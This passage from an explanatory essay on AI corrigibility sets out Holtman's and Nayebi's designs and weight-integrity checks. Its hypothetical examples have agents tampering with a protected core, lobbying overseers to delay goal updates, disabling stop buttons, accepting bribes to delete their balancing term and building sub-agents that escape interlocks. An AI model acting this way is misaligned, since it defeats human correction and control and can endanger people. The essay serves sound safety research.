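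A more serious difficulty is that the designers have to find the core in the model before they can put a wall around it. This is easy if the model is a readable list, but a model made up of millions of learned numbers has no entry labelled "core". Information about the core may be spread across many of those numbers, and the agent might relearn it if the designers managed to delete it. Holtman accepts that a learned planning model may be almost a black box, and proposes the wall only for models that people can read.

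This difficulty does not affect the interlocks, because designers leave them out of the part of the planning world that is written by hand. That part specifies a sequence of states and actions, the reward at each step and how far ahead the agent looks. The learning system supplies only the starting state and the planning model L, so designers can leave out an interlock, cap the reward or shorten the horizon without understanding how L works. To calculate the capped reward and the breach penalty, they need to know only which predicted values correspond to a few input registers.

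The motive to tamper, however, comes from L, which may correctly predict that a robot's arm can change a register. Designers who cannot read L cannot remove that prediction, so they can only use the cap and the penalty to remove the agent's incentive to act on it.

Counterfactual planning is most natural for an agent that has a separate planning model. Holtman thinks designers could also adapt model-free agents, and calls this very straightforward for the interlocks. A model-free agent has no equivalent of the imaginary wall, because it has no predicted world to put the wall in.

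### When the agent mispredicts the penalty

Holtman uses a thought experiment to show how the penalty could fail. The agent that runs the car factory covers one of its robots in pink polka dots. Its learning system has no record of how the breach sensors respond to such a robot, so it extrapolates badly from similar cases. It predicts that a polka-dotted robot has only a 0.027% chance per step of triggering the penalty while inside the core's building.

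The agent therefore sends the robot in to raise the production count. The radar sensors detect the robot when it enters, which should correct the prediction, but in the story the learning system adjusts too slowly. The robot corrupts the core's software, and the agent loses one of its proven safety properties. A few steps later the corrupted software sends signals that make the factory explode, killing several people.

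Good sensors don't help if the agent underestimates them. Suppose the robot needs seven steps inside the building. The real chance of detection is close to 100%, so a β of 2 would be more than enough to deter an agent that knew this. But the agent estimates the chance at about 7 × 0.027%, or 0.19%, so even a β of 200 gives an expected penalty of only 0.38B, which is less than tampering might earn. To be sure of deterring the agent, the designers would need a β of about 530, and they couldn't know this unless they had thought of polka dots.

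Holtman considers this sequence of errors very unlikely. A commercially viable learning system should usually predict better, and predicting whether radar will notice a robot looks easy compared with the predictions a self-driving car has to make. Engineers can also simulate such intrusions to decide how large the safety zone should be.

In a related example, the agent changes the factory's equipment to speed up production and fails to predict that the change will cause an explosion twenty minutes later. Holtman thinks the risk of this kind of mistake is harder to estimate. Protecting the core would not prevent it, because the core would be following its specified policy throughout.

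### A second agent outside the core

An agent with a well-protected core cannot make itself more intelligent by altering that core. But it might build a second agent elsewhere with a more powerful reasoning system, so that the two together are more capable than the first was alone. Holtman calls this the sub-agent problem. The first agent builds the sub-agent by following its own policy, which never changes.

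The sub-agent is unlikely to have copies of the first agent's interlocks. The first agent builds the sub-agent to earn more reward in the planning world, and adding a mechanism that might stop the sub-agent would not help it do that.

The limit on expected reward gives some protection, because the agent's expected reward includes whatever the sub-agent would contribute. Suppose the limit is 400,000 and the agent expects 250,000 from its present work. If it plans a sub-agent that would bring the total to 450,000, the interlock stops the agent before it can finish building the sub-agent. If the planned sub-agent would bring the total to only 350,000, the interlock lets the agent build it. But if that sub-agent later proves more capable and the total passes 400,000, the interlock stops the first agent and does not automatically stop the sub-agent.

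Researchers had identified this problem earlier. Holtman's 2019 corrigibility paper adopts a list of requirements for an agent with a shutdown button, including that the agent should have an incentive to build other agents only to the extent that those agents also obey shutdown commands. The agents in that paper satisfy the whole list, but a note Holtman added in 2020 describes a case where an agent does so and is still less corrigible than people would ideally like. By January 2021, Holtman was describing the general problem of stopping every possible sub-agent in an emergency as "still unsolved".

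The designers could try to write a ban on sub-agents into the specified policy, but they would then have to define what counts as a sub-agent. An automated production line already makes simple choices, and a rule strict enough to exclude every dangerous machine might also stop the agent from improving the factory.

### Checking the weights of deployed models

Holtman's designs protect a core, housed in a building, from robots. In a current language-model agent, a large part of the policy is a file of weights on a company's servers, and others besides the agent may want to alter it. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, examine how developers of the most advanced models can guard against secret or unauthorised changes. They consider possible attacks by foreign states, insiders, terrorist organisations and AI agents with goals their developers did not intend.

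For a model already in use, Banerjee and Aarne recommend periodically checking the weights against a reference hash. A hash is a short string that a program calculates from a file, and changing even one weight will almost certainly change the string. With an hourly check, altered weights could run unnoticed for only about an hour, provided the attacker could not also alter the check. Ideally, they would run the check through a channel that the hardware enforces.

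They are particularly concerned about an attacker who trains a corrupted model separately and substitutes it for the legitimate one. They propose that developers defend against this by cryptographically signing each saved version of a model and verifying its origin at every stage of development. Several people would have to authorise a new model before it is used, and an independent check would confirm that the deployed version is the one they authorised.

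A hash check doesn't work during training, because the weights change constantly and there is no stable reference to compare them with. Banerjee and Aarne suggest making training runs exactly repeatable, so that auditors could reproduce them. Developers could also record the weights and training data at every step, although this would probably require too much storage. Both ideas need more research.

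Banerjee and Aarne think a misaligned model could also tamper with its successor's training to pass on its own goals. AI companies give their models opportunities to do this by using them to write code and automate research. Banerjee and Aarne judged that the models of the time probably lacked the necessary abilities but might gain them in the near future.

Some deployed systems lack even a basic check for altered weights. *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (2026), a security analysis of the models that run on Apple devices, inspected code for handling the weight files and found nothing in it that verified them. Encrypting the weights hides them but does not reveal whether somebody has altered them. *Tessera* (2026), a design for delivering encrypted weights to AI chips, acknowledges this gap and outlines a fix that uses a tree of hashes.

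A matching hash shows that the weights are the ones the developers approved, but a language-model agent's behaviour also depends on its prompt, its stored notes and the software around the model. Banerjee and Aarne note that an attacker might replace the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. Developers can check a fixed prompt the same way they check the weights, but not a file of notes that the agent is supposed to edit.

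The household agent that rewrites its own weights poses a similar problem, because every successful edit changes the hash. Its developers would have to protect the program that tests and accepts edits, and record a new reference hash each time that program accepts one.

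## How can a fixed policy still be corrected?

A core that nothing can alter also preserves its designers' mistakes. If they chose the wrong goal, a realistic agent will resist anyone who tries to correct it.

Designers can make a fixed policy correctable by making the instruction an input to the policy instead of a part of it. Suppose a card at an orchard gate names a fruit, and a robot's policy is to read the card and pick that fruit. The owner can change the card from "apples" to "pears" at any time, and the robot will then pick pears under the same policy.

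For a simple robot, this is enough. A robot that plans may predict that the owner is about to change the card and that it will earn less afterwards, which gives it a reason to hide the card. An agent is *corrigible* if it does not resist when authorised people change its goals or shut it down. For an agent with a shutdown button, Holtman starts from five requirements that Nate Soares and colleagues set out in 2015:

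- The agent shuts down when somebody presses the button.
- It does not prevent people from pressing the button.
- It does not press the button itself or cause others to press it.
- It builds other agents only if they obey shutdown commands too.
- Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

Holtman's July 2020 design replaces the button with an input terminal that people can use to stop the agent or give it a new goal.

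### A container and a payload

The design uses two reward functions. The *container reward function* is built into the core and is meant to stay the same for the agent's whole life. The *payload reward function* comes from the terminal, where authorised people can upload a new one. In the simplest version, which Holtman calls the baseline agent, the container returns the current payload's score. A simulated car factory shows how the baseline agent goes wrong.

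The factory runs for 25 steps. At each step, the agent does one of three things:

- build 10 petrol cars;
- build 10 electric cars;
- build 9 petrol cars and use the remaining resources to lobby the people, which delays their next use of the terminal by L steps.

L is the agent's lobbying power. There are two payloads:

R_P = 2 × (new petrol cars) + 1 × (new electric cars)

R_E = −2 × (new petrol cars) + 1 × (new electric cars)

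The agent starts with R_P. The people later come to prefer electric cars, and if the agent does not lobby, they upload R_E just after its sixth action.

Before the update, the baseline agent earns 20 per step by building petrol cars. Afterwards the best it can do is 10, from electric cars. A lobbying step earns 18, so lobbying costs 2 and postpones a loss of 10 per step. With a discount factor of 0.9, the value in Holtman's simulator, these rules give the following optimal behaviour for the baseline agent:

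| Lobbying power L | Lobbying actions | The update comes after action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 7 |
| 0.4 | 8 | 10 |
| 0.6 | 12 | 14 |
| 0.8 | 23 | 25 |
| 1 | 19 | 25 |
| 2 | 10 | none of the 25 |
| 5 | 4 | none of the 25 |

A weak lobbyist gets one extra step of petrol production. An agent with a lobbying power of 0.8 lobbies almost all the time and delays the update until the end of the factory's life. Stronger agents achieve the same delay with less lobbying. The baseline agent obeys every update that arrives, but it tries to prevent updates from arriving.

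### The balancing term

Designers could try to remove the motive by choosing the rewards carefully. In Holtman's earlier version of the simulation, the agent can also lobby for an earlier change. With L at 0.6, the agent does not lobby if an electric car scores 2 after the change, the same as a petrol car before it. It lobbies to delay the change if an electric car scores 1.5, and to bring the change forward if an electric car scores 2.5. But the designers would have to fix the right score before switching the agent on, because if the people chose it at the time of the change, the agent would have a reason to lobby them about it.

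Stuart Armstrong, whose "indifference methods" Holtman builds on, proposed that the agent should calculate the right compensation itself when the change happens. To write this down, Holtman splits the state of the world into three parts, (i, p, x). The signal i is the payload now coming from the terminal, p is the payload from the step before, and x is everything else, including the people and the terminal's hardware. The container reward for a step from x to x′ is

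i(x, x′) if i = p, and

i(x, x′) + V_p(i, p, x) − V_i(i, p, x) if i ≠ p.

The term i(x, x′) is the current payload's score for the step. On most steps this is the whole reward. When the payload has just changed, the container adds the *balancing term*, V_p − V_i. V_p is the value of the present state to an agent that would pursue the old payload from now on, regardless of what happened at the terminal, and V_i is the same for the new payload. The difference is the value the agent loses when the payload changes. If the present state has a higher value under the new payload than under the old one, the term is negative and cancels the gain.

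Holtman illustrates this with a three-step run and a discount factor of 0.9. Without an update, the agent builds petrol cars throughout and collects 20 + 18 + 16.2 = 54.2. Suppose the people upload R_E after the first step. With two steps left, the old payload would have been worth 20 + 18 = 38 and the new one is worth 10 + 9 = 19, so the balancing term is 38 − 19 = 19. The second step earns 10 for electric cars plus the balancing term of 19, or 26.1 after discounting. The third earns 8.1 after discounting. The total is 20 + 26.1 + 8.1 = 54.2, the same as without the update.

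From the moment of the change, the most the agent can collect from the new payload is V_i. Adding the balancing term gives V_i + V_p − V_i = V_p, which is what the old payload would have been worth. Before the change, the agent therefore expects the same total whether or not the change happens, so it has no reason to give up anything to cause or prevent it. After the change, the balancing term is the same whichever action the agent takes, so the agent does what is best under the new payload.

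In the full simulation, 19 steps remain after the update. The old payload would have been worth 173 and the new one is worth 86.5, so the agent's score includes the difference, 86.5, as compensation. Lobbying would still lose the agent 2 and would no longer gain it anything. At every level of lobbying power, the agent with the balancing term builds petrol cars for six steps, receives the update on time and switches to electric cars.

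### What the two safety properties assume

Holtman proves two properties of this agent. The first, S1, is that in every state it takes the same action as an agent that pursues the current payload i and nothing else:

π_container(i, p, x) = π_i(i, p, x).

This agent therefore plans as though its payload will never change, even if its world model predicts the exact step of the update. The ignorant agent makes a similar assumption about its policy. That assumption was a defect, but here the designers included it deliberately and limited it to the payload.

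The second property, S2, is that the agent is indifferent to who or what controls the terminal's future signals. Suppose two worlds are identical except that a committee decides the next payload in one and any passerby can upload it in the other. S2 requires the agent to take the same action in both.

S1 assumes that p always equals the previous value of i, so that the core detects every change. S2 also assumes that the values of i and p inside the core affect the rest of the world only through the agent's actions. An agent could exploit a world where the second assumption fails. In the 2019 version, Holtman found that the agent had a reason to build a machine that reads the core and sabotages electric car production if it finds the bare electric-car reward function there. The sabotage never happens, because the real core always holds the full container. But it does happen in the imagined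 future the agent uses to calculate V_i, which lowers V_i and so increases the compensation the agent awards itself.

A learning agent can satisfy S2 as soon as it is switched on, because the property depends on how the agent calculates, not on what it knows. Holtman has the agent learn one function that predicts the next payload and another that predicts everything else. The second function has no access to i or p, so the assumptions hold inside the planning model however little the agent has learned. By contrast, a new agent can't guarantee that it will never break a vase, because it may not yet know what breaks vases.

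The guarantee does not hold for every kind of learner. In a discussion of the paper, Holtman warned that a Q-learning agent with the same container might start to undo updates, because doing so would return it to more familiar situations.

### What indifference leaves unprotected

An agent that does not care whether an update arrives has no reason to keep the terminal working. S2 covers the signals inside the core but not the terminal's hardware, which the agent may value as spare parts. In Holtman's stop-button simulation, a 1% change in car production is enough to change how the agent treats the button. If disabling the button reduces that step's production by 1%, the agent leaves the button alone. If production stays the same, the agent may or may not disable it. If production rises by 1%, the agent either disables the button or presses it.

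Designers therefore have to make interference difficult. Holtman suggests, for example, that a remote centre keep sending the core signed messages that permit it to continue. If the messages stop, the core acts as if the button had been pressed, so cutting the cable stops the agent. To disable this button, the agent would have to break the encryption or steal the key.

The container also needs protection. The agent's tendency to preserve its goals helps, because it now applies to the container and not to the payload, but a large enough offer can overcome it. In one simulation, a visitor offers the agent free petrol cars if it deletes its own balancing term. The agent refuses four cars and accepts six, after which it lobbies like the baseline agent. When Holtman adds a penalty of 10,000 for changing the reward function, the agent refuses 5,004 cars and accepts 5,006.

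Some lobbying can return even with the terminal and container intact. In Holtman's second factory, people react if the update seems to fail. After three steps of unwanted petrol cars, they attack the factory and disable its petrol machinery. The real agent obeys the update, so it never provokes them. But V_p describes a future in which an agent ignores the update and keeps building petrol cars until people attack. This predicted attack makes the compensation too small to make up for the end of petrol production, so the agent gains by delaying the update.

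The agent lobbies when L is between 0.4 and 0.8. Weaker agents would gain too little from lobbying. An agent with a power of 1 or more could hold off the attack in the imagined future, which restores most of the compensation, so it leaves the people alone. Holtman finds it encouraging that the safeguard works better for more powerful agents. This result comes from one small simulation, though, and agents in the middle of the range still manipulate people even though they satisfy S2.

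Planning as though the payload will never change also wastes resources. In another version, the agent can stop for one step to build machinery that raises production from 10 petrol cars per step to 16. It builds the machinery even at the sixth step, just before the update, and never uses it. Holtman calls this "bureaucratic blindness" and compares the agent to a government office that keeps awarding grants under the current rules until the day they change, although its staff know the scheme is failing.

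For the same reason, the agent neglects equipment that only a later payload would need. If the electric car machinery will break at step 10 unless the agent services it at step 3, the agent skips the service, switches to electric cars after the update and soon has nothing to do. Holtman corrects this by adding a penalty of 10,000 to the petrol payload, which applies whenever the factory's value for making electric cars falls below 5. The people can adjust this penalty later through the terminal.

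No adjustment to the agent protects people from their own decisions. If they change their minds again and upload R_P a second time, the agent goes back to building petrol cars, which adds to global warming. Holtman intends this, because the design is meant to leave people in control. It therefore matters a great deal who may use the terminal, since the owners of a factory may be making money from the behaviour that everybody else wants to correct.

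### Asking before every action

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, fixes more of the agent's goals and has people approve its actions one at a time. In each round, the agent sees part of the situation and may send a message to a human overseer. It can then act without permission, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for the overseer to allow it or shut the agent down. Five separate utility functions score the round:

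- U₁, deference, is 1 for waiting and −1 for acting alone or switching off.
- U₂, switch access, falls below 0 if the agent changes the chance that the off switch works.
- U₃, truthfulness, is 1 if everything in the agent's messages is true and −1 otherwise.
- U₄, caution, falls from 0 towards −1 as the agent's move changes what remains achievable afterwards.
- U₅ is the reward for the task itself, which lies between −B and B.

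The agent maximises a weighted sum of the five, with weights α₁ > α₂ > α₃ > α₄ > α₅. The weights must be far enough apart that no gain on a lower item can make up for a loss on a higher one. For deference, the condition is

α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅.

With B = 1, the weights 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1 satisfy this condition. An agent that waits scores at least 10 − 6 − 5 − 1 = −2, even if everything else goes as badly as possible. An agent that does not wait scores at most −10 + 6 + 1 = −3, so waiting is always better, however attractive the task. With similar conditions on the other weights, Nayebi proves that in a single round, an agent following any optimal policy waits, leaves the switch alone, tells the truth and minimizes its impact. Among the policies that meet these requirements, the agent picks the one that is best for the task.

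In Holtman's design, the permanent part is a rule for adopting new goals, which people enter at a terminal, and the agent acts freely between updates. In Nayebi's design, the five utilities and their weights are permanent, and the agent's caution score drops if anything changes them. People correct Nayebi's agent by refusing an action it proposes, before any damage occurs, but somebody has to judge every action. Users of Holtman's terminal may have to see the harm before they correct the agent.

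Nayebi shows that a corrigible agent with a careless overseer can do harm, much as people with access to a terminal can upload a bad payload. Suppose an action is worth −2 and shutting down is worth −1. If the overseer approves everything, the agent meets the requirements for corrigibility, but the result is −2. To prove that people benefit on balance, Nayebi assumes that the overseer shuts the agent down whenever the available information favours it, and that shutting down at the start does no harm on average.

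Nayebi uses separate utilities in response to another result, that no single reward function can meet all five requirements in every environment of a certain kind. These environments include an action that replaces all later rewards with a constant more than twice as large as any genuine reward. The agent in the proof takes this action because, like the hedonistic chess agent, it counts the new rewards as its own. Nayebi argues that the gaps between the weights avoid the problem. But a weighted sum is also a single number, and the same calculation would favour the action if the agent could reach it. The design is safe from this action only if the designers succeed in hard-coding the values, which is a requirement on the machine, like Holtman's permanent container.

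The proof is much weaker over many rounds, because what the agent loses now by not waiting has to outweigh anything it might gain later. If every round scores between −M and M, the loss now is at most 2M, while the later gains could reach 2M × γ/(1 − γ). The loss can exceed those gains only if γ is below ½. Nayebi's appendix gives this limit and a stricter one, ⅓ at best, for the caution score. At the car factory's γ of 0.9, the later gains could reach 18M. Nayebi proposes clipping the rewards when γ is higher, but clipping every round equally reduces the maximum loss and the maximum gains by the same factor, so the limit on γ does not change.

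An agent with imperfect estimates or planning can still fail below these limits, and the proven upper bound on its probability of failure rises quickly with the number of rounds. At a γ of 0.3, just under the strictest limit, the bound for ten rounds is more than 70,000 times the bound for one. Discounting is the cause, as it is for the ε-optimisers that get worse through self-modification.

The theorem for many rounds covers agents that create other agents, assuming each new agent inherits the five utilities unchanged. If an attacker overwrites them, the guarantee no longer applies. Nayebi proves that no program can then determine, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate the requirements. One can construct an agent that misbehaves if and only if some other program finishes running, so a general test would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.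 Testing for violations within a fixed number of steps is feasible, so an auditor might clear a modified agent for its next thousand steps, but not permanently.
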